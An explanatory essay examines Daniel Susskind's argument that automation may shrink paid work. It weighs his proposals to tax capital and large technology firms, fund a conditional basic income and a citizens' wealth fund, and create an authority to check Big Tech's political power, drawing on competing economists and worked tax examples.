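# Daniel Susskind on taxing capital, Big Tech and robots

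## Why Susskind wants a larger state

Daniel Susskind is a British economist who studies how technology affects work. He thinks machines may eventually leave too little well-paid work for everyone, and that the state would then have to share out the income that people now receive as wages. To fund this, he would tax the owners of capital and large technology firms. He thinks the principle behind a "robot tax" is sound, but he doubts the tax itself.

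Susskind worked in government before he became an academic. Penguin's short biography, *Daniel Susskind*, lists posts in the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit, the Policy Unit at 10 Downing Street and the Cabinet Office, as well as his current chair in business at Gresham College in London. His main statement of the argument is *A World Without Work* (2020). *Growth: A Reckoning* followed in April 2024, according to Oxford University's Economics Department. His newest book, a guide for parents, came out in Britain in September 2026 and in the United States in November, according to Leigh Bureau's *What Should My Children Do?*. He also sits on the expert panel of the British government's AI and the Future of Work Unit, which tracks AI's effects on the labour market and advises ministers on when to introduce new policies, according to Gresham College's *Professor Daniel Susskind advises Government's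 new AI and Future of Work Unit*.

### Two effects of a machine

People have feared for more than two centuries that machines would leave them without work, and so far they have been wrong, which counts against Susskind's argument. In a lecture in Oxford in January 2020, he said he had found an article on the subject in the *New York Times* in almost every decade since 1920. By 1940 the paper was already calling it an old argument. Anyone who worries now has to explain why the earlier fears were wrong and why that explanation might stop holding.

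Susskind's explanation is that machines substitute for workers at the tasks they take over, but also complement them by raising demand for their work at tasks no machine can yet do. This complementing effect works in several ways. Machines can make workers better at their jobs, as a satnav does for a taxi driver. Higher productivity also raises incomes, so people buy more things, some of which need other people to make them. The British economy is more than a hundred times the size it was 300 years ago. The economy also shifts from farms to factories to offices, so people who lose their work in one trade find openings in another. For three centuries, the complementing effect has outweighed the substituting effect.

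Susskind says that could change because of "task encroachment", his name for the steady spread of machines into tasks that only people used to do. Economists long expected the spread to stop at routine tasks. In David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane's account, machines could do these tasks because people can spell out the rules for them, but could not do tasks that call for judgement or creativity, which people perform without being able to say how.

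Susskind thinks that line no longer holds, because engineers stopped copying people. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he gives the example of a Stanford system that can tell whether a freckle is cancerous as accurately as leading dermatologists. It looks for similarities between the new picture and 129,450 earlier cases instead of following a dermatologist's reasoning. A machine can therefore do the task even if a doctor cannot explain her own judgement.

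More encroachment means more substitution, but it may also weaken the complementing effect, and the rest of the argument depends on this second claim. A satnav helps the driver only as long as people drive better than software does. After that, it doesn't matter how much a satnav would improve a human driver. The same problem applies to growth. A richer country will buy more goods, but this creates work for people only where they are still the better or cheaper way to produce them. If new industries appear, machines may do the new tasks from the start.

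British farming is his best-known illustration. It produces about five times what it did in 1860 with a tenth of the workers, so each worker produces roughly fifty times as much. British manufacturing produces about 150 per cent more than in 1948 with 60 per cent fewer workers. Demand for workers fell in both industries even though demand for their products rose.

Susskind grants in the book that the comparison with farming has its limits. The people who left the land mostly found work in factories and later in offices, as the complementing effect took its usual course. Farming does show that a sector can grow without hiring more people. Extending this to the whole economy requires the further claim that no new sector will employ the people whom the old ones let go, and Susskind has no proof of that. He says only that no economic law guarantees enough demand for the tasks that remain to people.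 That seems right, but it shows only that work could run short.

### Frictional now, structural later

Susskind expects paid work to decline slowly, in two stages, rather than collapse suddenly. In the first, which he calls frictional technological unemployment, jobs exist but people cannot or will not take them. They may lack the skills, live in the wrong place, or feel that the work doesn't fit their identity. Some American men who lose factory work, for example, would rather have no job than one in a field such as nursing, where more than nine in ten workers are women. In the second stage, structural technological unemployment, there is not enough paid work for everyone who wants it.

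The difference matters for policy because training can only help people into jobs that exist. If there are no jobs, the state has to supply an income by some other means. In 2020 Susskind thought that day was some way off. In *Book Interview*, Philipp Carlsson-Szlezak (2020), chief economist of the Boston Consulting Group, asked him how to prepare children then at school. Susskind answered that the main problem for the next decade or so would be frictional and that the best response was education. He spoke to Fitch of "the next couple of decades" and added that the time for any kind of basic income had not quite come. On that timetable, the large payments and the taxes to fund them would come in the 2030s at the earliest.

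He also told Fitch then that he did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with abilities as broad as a person's, any time soon. The book mentions a survey in which computer scientists gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, and he found this hard to believe. He thought that even at the end of the century, some tasks would be too difficult or too unprofitable to automate, and people would prefer to have humans do others.

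By April 2026 his view had shifted. In *A World Without Work*, the notes for a Gresham lecture with the same title as his book, Susskind (2026) discusses technology executives' claim that within five to ten years they will build an AI that can outperform people at every economically useful task. He argues that this is possible but not inevitable.

The change is smaller than it looks. His 2020 argument required machines to do more, but not everything, so it did not depend on his doubts about AGI. The timetable does change, but the lecture notes give only the executives' dates, not his own.

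He also does not think that AGI would end all work. In his 2025 essay, *What will remain for people to do*, he argues that some tasks would be left for people even if machines could perform every economically useful task more productively. Some people will want to watch a human chess player, and some decisions seem to call for a human conscience. The more technical reason is comparative advantage. If Lionel Messi were the world's fastest knitter as well as its best footballer, he should still leave the knitting to others, because every hour he spent on it would be an hour away from football. Similarly, it makes sense to use machines where their lead over people is largest, and to leave people the tasks where it is smallest.

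But Susskind adds that we can't infer anything about wages from this. They might be low because, where customers don't mind who does the job, an employer won't pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same work, and that limit falls as machines get cheaper. Even if everyone had work, many might not earn enough to live on.

Judging by the latest employment figures, none of this has happened yet. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, and revisions took another 78,000 off the previous two months (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Yet unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the fall to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by a million over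 the year. One analyst, Carl Weinberg, took the figures as a sign that the economy was at or near full employment, with too few workers to fill new jobs.

Britain's unemployment rate fell to 4.6 per cent in the three months to September, and employment rose by an estimated 155,000. But EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026) reports the statistics office's warning that changes to its survey make short-term movements less certain. Youth unemployment is still high, according to Boursorama's *Royaume-Uni* (2026).

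Rates like these are strong evidence against structural technological unemployment today. They are weaker evidence against the frictional kind, because the unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work. A machinist who turns down a nursing job and stops looking is no longer counted. A shrinking labour force could mean that many people have done the same, but retirement or lower immigration would also shrink it.

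Murnane, one of the three economists behind the routine-task account, reviewed Susskind's new book in November. In *Guiding Kids to Adapt to a Future With AI*, Murnane (2026) calls the evidence mixed: AI has reduced demand for people in customer service, data entry and bookkeeping, and raised it in engineering, data science, construction, and heating and cooling. This is roughly what Susskind predicted for the 2020s, but someone who thought the complementing effect would always be stronger would have predicted it too, so the evidence does not yet favor either view.

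### Sharing out income without wages

If Susskind is right about the later stage, a country that reaches it will be rich, probably richer than any before it, because its machines will produce so much. It will also face what he calls the distribution problem. Most people own little that earns an income except their human capital, the skills and knowledge for which an employer pays them. Traditional capital, which includes machines, software, buildings and shares, belongs disproportionately to a few. When machines do more of the work, more of the income goes to their owners, and wages no longer share out what the economy produces. Susskind regards present inequality as a mild form of the same problem, because some people already earn very little from their human capital and some would earn nothing if there were less work.

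Carlsson-Szlezak doubted that the gains would concentrate in this way. He argued that the owners have to spend their income on something, and that some of that spending should create demand for labour, perhaps for more personal and bespoke services. Susskind accepted that some of it would, but worried that the demand might not be enough to employ everyone who wanted a job.

Carlsson-Szlezak's other objection is harder to answer, and Susskind admitted that he had not treated it systematically in the book. The objection is that technology makes things cheaper. Carmakers have kept automating for a century, yet Ford, Volkswagen and Toyota are not massively profitable, because competition forced them to pass much of the gain to drivers as better and cheaper cars. If machines come to make everything, prices should fall and real incomes should rise, with no need for the state to redistribute anything.

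Susskind replied that not all prices have fallen. Consumer goods have become cheaper, but education and healthcare have become much more expensive, particularly in the United States. Carlsson-Szlezak answered that services resisted automation because machines could not replace human contact, and that AI may change that. Susskind's better point was that low prices only help people who have money to spend. Someone with no wage and no capital could not buy bread even at a tenth of today's price. The objection still matters, because if prices do fall, a modest payment will buy a decent life and the state will need to raise less than it would at today's prices.

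Susskind thinks the state should make the payment, because only the state can replace the labour market on this scale. He calls the result the Big State. "It's a big state of distribution," he told Carlsson-Szlezak. Firms would go on making things for profit, and the state would make sure everyone got a share, partly through cash and partly, he suggests, through a citizens' wealth fund that owns assets on everyone's behalf. He does not want officials to plan production, since markets did that better than the state in the twentieth century.

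He found support for this in the pandemic. In the preface to the 2021 paperback, he says that the British government at one stage covered up to four-fifths of the pay of 9.6 million people, over a third of the country's employees. He concludes that there is no credible alternative to the state when work disappears. The episode shows that a government can pay millions of people at short notice. It offers much less guidance on how to keep paying them, because governments borrowed the money. Susskind notes that Britain was on course for a peacetime borrowing record.

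The cash would be paid as a conditional basic income, a regular payment in return for some socially valued activity outside paid work. Susskind prefers this to a universal basic income, which everyone would receive unconditionally. A universal payment would solve the distribution problem, but he thinks it would leave the "contribution problem". People accept paying into a common pot partly because they believe that everyone who can is doing the same, through work and taxes. If some people only draw from the pot, that solidarity may not last. Susskind therefore wants those who cannot contribute through a job to contribute in another way, which their community would help to define.

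His model is volunteering. About 15 million people in Britain do it regularly, roughly half the number in paid work, and Andy Haldane of the Bank of England valued it at about £50 billion a year. Carlsson-Szlezak objected that volunteers choose what to do, whereas under Susskind's scheme the community would choose. Susskind agreed that society would make demands on part of people's free time and leave the rest to them. That makes the payment look rather like a wage, with the community as employer, though perhaps this is no great defect, since the point was to replace what wages do.

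The payment would certainly be expensive. When Carlsson-Szlezak asked whether a country could afford it, Susskind replied that the pandemic had made governments more willing to spend and that technology would make society as a whole more prosperous. He put no figure on the payment or its cost, and his answer leaves open who would pay. He is right about the total, but by his own account the new prosperity would go to those who own the machines, while the wages that governments now tax would shrink.

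## Taxing capital and the very wealthy

Susskind argues that if profits replace wages, the state should tax the people who receive the profits and the workers whose skills machines have not devalued. Forbes' *Review Of 'A World Without Work' (Part 2)* quotes him as saying that the Big State would tax "those who manage to retain valuable capital and income in the future" and share the money with those who do not.

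### Whom he would tax

Three groups fit that description: workers whose skills keep their value, owners of traditional capital, and large firms. The workers would pay income tax at up to 70 per cent, the only rate given on the Forbes list. Susskind argues from economic theory that this is the best rate for the most prosperous. Owners would pay higher taxes on capital gains and inheritance, plus a general tax on wealth, and firms would pay more corporate tax.

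Tax economists calculate such figures by finding the top rate that would raise the most money. A higher rate takes more of each pound above the threshold, but high earners respond by working less, leaving, or finding ways to report less income. The revenue-maximising rate is 1/(1 + a × e), where e measures how strongly reported income responds to the share people keep, and a measures how quickly the number of top earners falls as income rises. In the United States a is about 1.5, so the formula gives 73 per cent if e is 0.25 and 57 per cent if e is 0.5. Economists disagree about e, so 70 per cent is one defensible answer among several. That rate includes every tax on the extra pound, including social security contributions and VAT, so the income tax rate would be somewhat lower.

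Susskind argues that as machines take over more tasks, fewer well-paid workers will remain and the Big State will depend more on taxing the owners of capital. There may be few of these owners too. *A brave new workless world*, a review in strategy+business, explains that AI needs so much data that the industry suits a small number of large companies, whose stockholders would then collect the profits from the machines' work.

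Owners are harder to tax than workers because much of their gain never appears as income. A founder whose shares rise by £1 billion in a year usually owes nothing on the increase if she sells none of them. An annual wealth tax would cover her shares, but officials would have to value private companies, land and paintings every year. A writer in the British magazine Prospect calls this "a tax man's nightmare" and prefers a tax on estates, which officials need to value only once, after the owner dies.

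The drawback of an estate tax is the delay, since someone who makes a fortune from AI at 35 might not pay for another 50 years. Britain's inheritance tax raises only about £8 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of all tax revenue. Susskind would use both taxes, which is probably right if the government needs the money within a working lifetime, but the valuation problem remains.

Susskind was less specific in his April 2026 lecture, where he presented the distribution problem as an open question, proposed no tax, and predicted "immense disagreement" about how to respond.

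### How much the state would need

A hypothetical economy illustrates how much revenue a state could lose when income shifts from workers to owners. Suppose workers receive 60 of an output of 100 and owners receive 40, and the state taxes wages at 30 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent. It collects 18 from workers and 6 from owners, or 24 in all. If the workers' share falls to 40 while output and tax rates stay the same, it collects 12 from workers and 9 from owners, or 21. To get back to 24, the state could either raise the tax on capital income to 20 per cent or keep the old rates and wait for output to grow by about 14 per cent, which would take nine years at 1.5 per cent a year.

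A falling labour share is less alarming than talk of a collapsing tax base suggests. Even if it fell to 40 per cent, far below anything in modern British experience, raising one tax rate by five percentage points would make up the lost revenue.

Even that may be hard to discuss in public. In *Who pays tax after the AI revolution?*, Ansell (2026) recalls suggesting, in a paper on British taxes for the think tank IPPR, that the wealthiest pensioners still in work should pay slightly more tax. The suggestion made the front pages and brought him angry letters. His much larger proposals, on how to pay for public spending if AI erodes the tax base, made no tabloid headlines.

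The basic income would cost far more than the lost revenue. The following figures are rounded, and the calculation is not Susskind's. Britain has about 55 million adults, collects about £1 trillion a year in tax and produces about £3 trillion. Paying every adult £10,000 a year, somewhat less than the full state pension, would cost £550 billion, which is more than half of all tax and about 18 per cent of output. The state could recover some of this by replacing existing pensions and benefits, which cost around £300 billion, but many disabled people and tenants now receive more than £10,000 and would lose money.

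In the invented economy, a payment of this size raises the revenue the state needs from 24 to 42. Workers still pay 12, so owners must pay 30 out of an income of 60, a rate of 50 per cent. But a conditional payment need not go to everyone. If a quarter of adults received it, the cost would be about £140 billion, or just under 5 per cent of output, and the tax rate on capital income would be about 28 per cent. The number of people out of work therefore matters much more to Susskind's plan than the fall in the labour share.

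On these numbers, Susskind's appeal to future growth in his exchange with Carlsson-Szlezak is stronger than it might seem. If output doubled to 200 with a labour share of 40 per cent, the old tax rates would raise 42, enough for both today's spending and the universal payment. But at 1.5 per cent growth a year, output would take about 47 years to double. The state would also have to hold the payment and all its other spending at today's level while the country became twice as rich, so people living on the payment would fall steadily further behind.

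Elon Musk expects growth to make the question irrelevant. He predicts that robots and AI will supply more than people could consume, and that within 10 or 20 years nobody will need to save for retirement. UTS's *Do tech billionaires dream of shared abundance?* (2026) contrasts these predictions with *We Need to Tax Billionaires*, a book by the French economist Gabriel Zucman. Susskind's point that low prices help only people with money to spend also applies to Musk's predictions.

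Taxing billionaires would not be enough either. Zucman proposed to the G20 in 2024 that they each pay at least 2 per cent of their wealth in tax every year, which he estimated would raise $200–250 billion worldwide. That is about a third of the cost of giving every British adult £10,000. A state that relied on capital taxes for a universal payment would have to tax many people who are merely comfortable, including future pensioners, whose pension funds own a good deal of traditional capital.

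### Owning capital as well as taxing it

Susskind also wants the state to own some of the capital. Mass education spread human capital widely in the twentieth century, and he told Fitch that governments will now need to share out traditional capital in the same way, through the citizens' wealth fund. Whereas a tax takes part of the profits after private owners have received them, the fund makes the public one of the owners, so the public's income rises with profits without any change in tax rates. He prefers a fund to giving each person shares because he thinks most people lack the knowledge to manage them.

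His examples are Norway's sovereign wealth fund, worth about a trillion dollars when he spoke in 2020, and the Alaska Permanent Fund, then worth about $60 billion. By the end of 2025 Norway's fund had roughly doubled and Alaska's had passed $80 billion. Alaska sends its residents a yearly cheque, while Norway uses its fund to pay for part of the government's budget. Norway's rule is to spend about 3 per cent of the fund a year, so that the capital lasts. Shared among Norway's 5.6 million people, that would be a little over $10,000 each a year, close to a basic income.

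But Norway and Alaska filled their funds with oil money, and Britain has no comparable windfall. At an annual return of 3 per cent, it would need a fund of about £18 trillion, or six times what the country produces in a year, to pay every adult £10,000 a year. Paying a quarter of adults would take about £4.6 trillion. Returns might be higher in an economy where most income came from machines. Even then, the state would first have to buy the assets with taxes or borrowing, so for several decades a fund could only supplement the taxes on Susskind's list.

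The Forbes reviewer calls the idea expropriation. That label would be fair if the state seized shares without paying for them, but not if it bought them at the market price, as Norway does.

In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) suggests another way to fill a fund. His proposed National AI Dividend Fund would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a company to create value. The state has bargaining power because AI companies need electricity and grid connections. Another 315 data-centre projects had applied to join the British grid by July, and companies such as Microsoft were getting connection dates as late as 2033. A government that could offer an earlier date might ask for a stake in return.

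Byrne has a more immediate purpose than Susskind. He wants British firms to adopt AI faster, and he worries that workers will resist if they think only investors will gain. In a King's College London poll in May, 65 per cent of the public expected the benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7 per cent expected everyone to share them fairly. A fund could start to address that problem long before any structural unemployment. It might still miss much of the money, since a stake in a data centre in Lincolnshire does not include a share of the American company whose models run there.

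Some of the largest gains may also go to unlisted companies. Trammell points out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that a foreign ruler can invest directly in such a company, but an ordinary American cannot do so through a retirement account. This favours a public fund, which could buy stakes that citizens could not buy for themselves.

### Consumption taxes first

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) share Susskind's worry that AI will erode tax revenue from workers, but they would not start by taxing capital more heavily. Their reason is the difference between a normal return, which is the minimum an investor needs to invest, and economic rent, which is anything above that. Suppose an investor will buy a machine only if it earns at least 5 per cent a year. If it earns exactly 5 per cent, a tax on that income stops the purchase. If it earns 12 per cent, 7 percentage points are rent, and the state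 can take most of that without changing the investor's decision.

While people still own the machines and spend the proceeds, Korinek and Lockwood would therefore rely mainly on taxes on consumption. In the invented economy, if people spend 80 of the 100 and invest the other 20, a 30 per cent tax on spending raises 24 whatever the labour share is. Owners pay the tax when they spend their profits, but not when they invest in new machines. Korinek and Lockwood would tax capital more heavily later, when autonomous AI systems use so much of the economy's output that human consumption is too small a tax base.

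A tax on spending is a serious alternative, and may well be better for raising money alone. But a person on a basic income spends nearly all of it, so a 30 per cent tax takes nearly 30 per cent of her income. A billionaire who spends a hundredth of his fortune pays the tax only on that hundredth. The state can compensate the poor with a larger payment, but the billionaire's fortune and the influence it buys keep growing. Susskind's case for taxing capital is strongest here, because he wants to limit inequality as well as raise revenue. Trammell goes further, arguing that if machines did all the work and the rich did not become unprecedentedly generous, a global and highly progressive tax on capital would be "essentially the only way" to keep inequality from becoming extreme.

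The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Korinek and Lockwood would tax rents from the start where governments can identify them. If most AI profits turn out to be rents, Korinek and Lockwood would tax much of what Susskind wants to tax.

### Is labour losing ground?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, denied in 2026 both that workers are losing ground to capital and that governments tax capital too lightly.

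The historical record partly supports Cato on the labour share. In the 1960s the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor noted that workers had long received about two-thirds of national income and owners of capital about one-third, and that pattern has mostly held. Labour's share in America has fallen on some measures, but the size of the fall depends on how statisticians divide self-employed people's earnings between pay and profit, and whether they subtract the cost of replacing worn-out equipment.

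Where wealth has grown faster than income, the main cause may be policy rather than machines. In *Talking again with Gabriel Zucman*, Zucman told Krugman that the explanation he finds most convincing is a series of policy changes since the 1980s that favoured owners. Governments lifted rent controls, for example, and cut taxes on company profits from a world average of nearly 50 per cent. A lower profit tax raises a company's value even if the company doesn't automate. If investors value a company at 20 times its after-tax profit, one that earns £10 million before tax is worth £100 million when the tax rate is 50 per cent and £150 million when it is 25 per cent.

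Susskind's argument is about what happens once machines outperform people at most tasks, so none of this refutes it. But he cannot use the record so far as evidence that the shift has begun. Forecasts are not much more reliable. Krugman reports that his views on AI and incomes changed in less than four months, and that he has become more sceptical of some of the extreme scenarios.

Cato's other claim, about tax, is weaker, at least for the United States. Acemoglu (2020) documents that the United States taxes capital lightly compared with labour and subsidises businesses' use of it. That would be a reason to reconsider capital taxes even if the labour share never changed.

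### Can capital leave?

Owners of capital can move their money, their companies and themselves to countries with lower taxes more easily than most workers can move. If enough of them do, a higher tax rate may raise little revenue. Zucman has spent much of his career measuring offshore wealth and the profits that companies shift to tax havens, but he argues that tax competition and avoidance are "policy choices" rather than inevitable. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so a rich American cannot escape US tax just by moving to Monaco. Other countries could tax departing residents on the gains they made before they left.

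How far this reply helps Susskind depends on how much he needs to raise. A limited basic income would require a 28 per cent tax on capital income, which looks achievable because Britain's headline corporation tax rate is already 25 per cent, although companies often pay less than that. A 50 per cent rate would be much harder to sustain. Governments charged companies nearly that much in the 1980s, but many of them had, until shortly before, restricted the movement of money across borders. A country that tried it alone today would rely on its neighbours not to undercut it.

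## Taxing and restraining Big Tech

Large technology firms are among the owners of capital best able to move profits abroad. Susskind wants them to pay more tax and to face limits on their political power, which he considers the greater worry.

### Why a few firms may collect the profits

Susskind expects the technology industry to stay concentrated. In his 2021 preface, he notes that five technology companies at one point made up more than 20 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. According to getAbstract's summary of the book, the industry will stay concentrated mainly because digital infrastructure is expensive to build and networks become more valuable as more people join them. Large firms also buy smaller ones. Susskind does not think monopoly is always bad, since a company as rich as Apple can afford experiments that fail.

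Big Tech companies also employ few people for their size. In his Oxford lecture, Susskind compared AT&T, the most valuable American company in 1964, with Microsoft, the most valuable in 2019. AT&T had about 760,000 employees and Microsoft had 131,000.

This matters for public finances because governments tax wages more heavily than profits. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* puts the average tax on labour in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, at 34.9 per cent of what an employer pays for a worker. Apple and Google pay about 15.6 per cent of their profits. At those rates, a worker who costs $100,000 a year brings in about $34,900 in tax. If a firm replaces her with software that costs almost nothing and keeps the whole saving as profit, the government gets about $15,600. It may collect more when shareholders receive dividends or sell their shares,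 but they can often delay this for years.

Susskind proposes a higher corporate tax but does not specify a rate or estimate the revenue. A higher rate would achieve little if firms could book their profits elsewhere.

### How profits escape tax

Suppose a software company earns $10 billion in profit in a country that taxes profits at 25 per cent. It should owe $2.5 billion. Instead, it transfers its code and brand to a subsidiary in a country with no profit tax, then pays the subsidiary $8 billion a year for the right to use them. The fee counts as a business cost, so the company reports only $2 billion in profit at home and pays $0.5 billion in tax.

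Tax authorities try to prevent this by requiring related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay. That works tolerably well for steel, which has a market price, but nobody sells the code of a dominant search engine on the open market, so officials have little to compare the fee with.

Real cases have been more extreme than the invented one. The European Commission concluded in 2016 that an Apple subsidiary in Ireland had paid 0.005 per cent tax on its European profits in 2014, or €50 on every million. The EU's highest court upheld the Commission's decision in 2024, which left Apple owing Ireland €13 billion. Apple's current rate suggests that the worst loopholes have closed, but Windfall Trust still cites estimates that profit shifting costs governments between $100 billion and $240 billion a year. It also says that firms shift around 40 per cent of global corporate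 profits, but the underlying estimate, by Zucman and two colleagues, covers only profits that multinationals earn outside their home countries.

A minimum tax recovers part of the loss. If the invented company had to pay 15 per cent on the $8 billion it shifted, with no exemptions, it would owe another $1.2 billion, bringing its total tax to $1.7 billion. It would still save $0.8 billion by shifting profits, so the practice would become less profitable but would not disappear.

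### What governments have agreed

The OECD has led negotiations on a minimum tax of this kind, and more than 140 countries committed to the plan. It applies to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a subsidiary pays less than 15 per cent, the parent company's country can collect the difference. If that country declines, other countries where the group operates can collect it.

The United States withdrew its support in January 2025. A year later the OECD brokered an arrangement that exempts American multinationals, including most of the companies Susskind has in mind. A country can still apply a domestic minimum tax to profits that American firms book there, and the United States has its own minimum tax on their foreign earnings. But if the invented company were American and its tax haven charged nothing, no other foreign government could use the OECD rules to collect the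 missing $1.2 billion.

The other half of the OECD plan would change which countries can tax the profits. Windfall Trust reports that Google pays more than 80 per cent of its corporate tax in the United States, which provides less than half of its revenue. Under the plan, the largest multinationals would have to assign a quarter of their profits above a 10 per cent margin to the countries where their customers are. A firm with $100 billion in revenue and $30 billion in profit would have $20 billion above the margin, so $5 billion would be shared out. If a tenth of its sales were in France, France could tax $0.5 billion, raising $125 million at its 25 per cent rate. Even this modest change has stalled, mainly because of American objections.

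Some countries introduced digital services taxes instead of waiting. Britain's, which began in 2020, takes 2 per cent of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. Revenue is harder to shift than profit because the users stay where they are. But a tax on revenue ignores costs, so a 2 per cent rate takes a twentieth of the profit of a firm with a 40 per cent margin and a fifth of the profit of a firm with a 10 per cent margin. Britain's law makes an exception for low margins. Firms can also pass the tax on, and Google and Amazon raised their charges to British advertisers and sellers soon after it began.

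These taxes can also provoke retaliation. Canada dropped its version in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A government that wants more tax from American technology firms therefore has to consider how the US government will respond, whether it acts alone or through the OECD.

### A higher floor or a tax on rents

Windfall Trust proposes building on the OECD plan with a progressive global corporate tax, under which the largest and most profitable multinationals would pay a higher rate than other firms. The minimum rate would rise in stages, perhaps to 25 per cent, until it exceeded the ordinary rate in most countries. Customers' countries could also tax up to half of the profits above the margin, instead of a quarter.

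At a 25 per cent minimum, the invented company would pay $2.5 billion wherever it booked its profits, so shifting them would save nothing. Windfall Trust estimates that this rate would raise at least $400 billion a year worldwide, compared with the OECD's estimate of $155–190 billion at 15 per cent. But the larger sum looks unattainable while American companies are exempt.

Windfall Trust concedes that the politics are unfavourable and describes the tax as a long-term strategy. It notes that crises can make radical policies acceptable, as the pandemic did with direct payments to citizens. But as the profits of the leading AI companies grow, the United States, where they are based, gains more from refusing to share the tax, so American agreement may become less likely even if AI makes the proposal more necessary.

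By contrast, the tax economists Shafik Hebous and Alexander Klemm argued in 2026 that governments should tax economic rents rather than AI as such. Suppose a company has spent $40 billion on data centres and its investors need a return of 5 per cent, or $2 billion a year. If it earns $10 billion, a tax of about 31 per cent on the $8 billion of rent above that return raises as much as an ordinary 25 per cent profit tax. If it earns only $2 billion, the profit tax still raises $0.5 billion, while the rent tax raises nothing.

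A tax on rents is also better aimed than one that rises with a company's total profit. A supermarket chain that earns $10 billion on $200 billion of capital is making an ordinary return, but its size could put it in the top bracket. A much smaller software firm with enormous margins could avoid that bracket. A rent tax would apply only to returns above the ordinary level, whether they came from AI, a patent or a well-placed port.

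However, a rent tax does not prevent profit shifting. Much of a technology firm's rent comes from code and brands, which are the easiest assets to move to a tax haven. Hebous and Klemm's principle therefore needs international rules like Windfall Trust's to work on Big Tech. Countries could combine the two by taxing rents where the customers are. The stalled OECD plan does this crudely by treating profit above a 10 per cent margin as excess.

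### Power over how people live together

Susskind would still worry about technology companies if they all paid their taxes in full. He told Carlsson-Szlezak that people in the twentieth century feared large corporations mainly for their economic power, such as high profits and control of a market. He thinks people in this century should be more concerned about political power, meaning effects on liberty, democracy and social justice. His concern extends beyond lobbying and elections to influence over "the social scaffolding on which we all live our lives", citing Facebook's role in the 2016 American election and Twitter's effect on the information people see.

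On Five Books, a website where experts recommend books, Susskind connects this concern with *Future Politics*, by his brother Jamie Susskind. Daniel Susskind raised the concern again after his 2020 book, in his April 2026 lecture notes, where he lists the political power of technology companies as one of the main problems of a world with less work.

Susskind argues that competition policy cannot deal with Big Tech's political power. An economist at a competition authority can estimate whether a merger will raise prices, but has no comparable method for deciding whether a news feed has damaged public debate. Carlsson-Szlezak suggested that people tolerate the technology giants because their services are free or nearly so. Susskind replied that a backlash had already begun and ought to go further. The low prices arguably support his point, since a free service will pass most tests of consumer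 harm however much it influences its users.

AI could extend this influence beyond social media. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) argues that as hospitals, schools, banks and public offices come to depend on AI, the firms that control the models take on roles that used to belong to public institutions. For example, if a benefits office used one company's model to assess claims, an engineer who changed the model could affect who received money without voters having a say.

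Susskind separates the two kinds of power too sharply, though. An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argues that market dominance itself harms democracy because it removes the variety of firms that an open society depends on. A search engine that buries a news story matters much more if it is the only one people use. Competition authorities can therefore reduce political power, without measuring it, by preserving alternatives. But they cannot remove it altogether, because ten competing social networks might all promote the angriest posts, and then breaking up the largest would not help much.

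### An authority outside the state

To address Big Tech's political power, Susskind proposes a new regulator, the Political Power Oversight Authority. According to the book, as quoted in Forbes, it would "inspect particular companies and scrutinize their technologies" to decide whether they had too much political power or were abusing it. He models it on competition authorities, which monitor economic power, but told Carlsson-Szlezak that it would need very different staff from the economists who work at those authorities.

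In *Regulating Digital Industries*, the policy scholar Mark MacCarthy (2023) instead proposes a single agency for competition, privacy and free speech. This has an advantage over Susskind's division of labour, because these aims can conflict. Forcing a dominant platform to share its data, for example, would help smaller rivals but spread users' personal information more widely, so separate regulators might give the platform contradictory orders.

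Susskind opposes nationalising the companies, which he considers a common mistake on the left because the state can abuse the same technologies. He cites China's use of them to watch its citizens and shape their behaviour. Forbes nevertheless compares his Authority with China's campaign against its own technology companies, such as Ant Group and Didi. The comparison is unfair to his intention, since the Chinese state ran that campaign. He wants a body that the state does not control, though it may not be possible to create one.

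Carlsson-Szlezak doubted that the Authority could be apolitical. He said that people contest public institutions more than ever and that in many countries the monopolies already have deep influence within the state. Susskind replied that the Authority would be explicitly independent of the state.

This answers only part of the objection. Independence might stop a government from turning the Authority against its critics, but it would not stop the companies from influencing the Authority. They could hire its staff, supply most of its technical information and fund the research it relied on. The Authority also cannot be wholly outside the state. A company will not open its systems to inspectors unless the law compels it to. Somebody has to write that law, appoint the inspectors and pay them, and Susskind did not say who. The Authority he describes is closer to a central bank or a court, which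 belongs to the state but has some protection from ministers. Long fixed terms, appointments that need support from several parties, and funding from a levy on the industry would help.

Shielding the authority too much from politics is also risky. The political theorist Samuel Bagg (2020) accepts that a powerful bureaucracy beyond popular oversight is dangerous, but warns that critics neglect the danger of giving public bodies too little power. An authority that rules on liberty and social justice makes political judgements, and voters need some way to reverse them. Susskind is right to make it independent of ministers, but it should still answer to a parliament and the courts.

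The European Union's experience suggests that Carlsson-Szlezak's worry was realistic. Its Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they pose to elections and public debate. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million under the act for failures of transparency. Although this was a fairly technical matter, the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the fine an attack on American technology platforms. A ruling on whether a company had too much political power would be far more contentious.

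### What a profit tax leaves unchanged

A tax on profits reduces the political power of companies and their shareholders in one way, by leaving them less money for lobbying, campaign donations and buying newspapers. But it gives a company no reason to redesign its products. If a platform can earn $10 billion by promoting angry posts and $9 billion by promoting calmer ones, a 25 per cent tax leaves it with $7.5 billion or $6.75 billion, so angry posts are still more profitable.

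A more specific tax could change that choice. In 2019 the economist Paul Romer proposed taxing revenue from targeted advertising, at higher rates for larger companies, to encourage them to charge subscriptions or split up. Such a tax would be a poor way to fund a basic income, because the more it changed companies' behaviour, the less it would raise.

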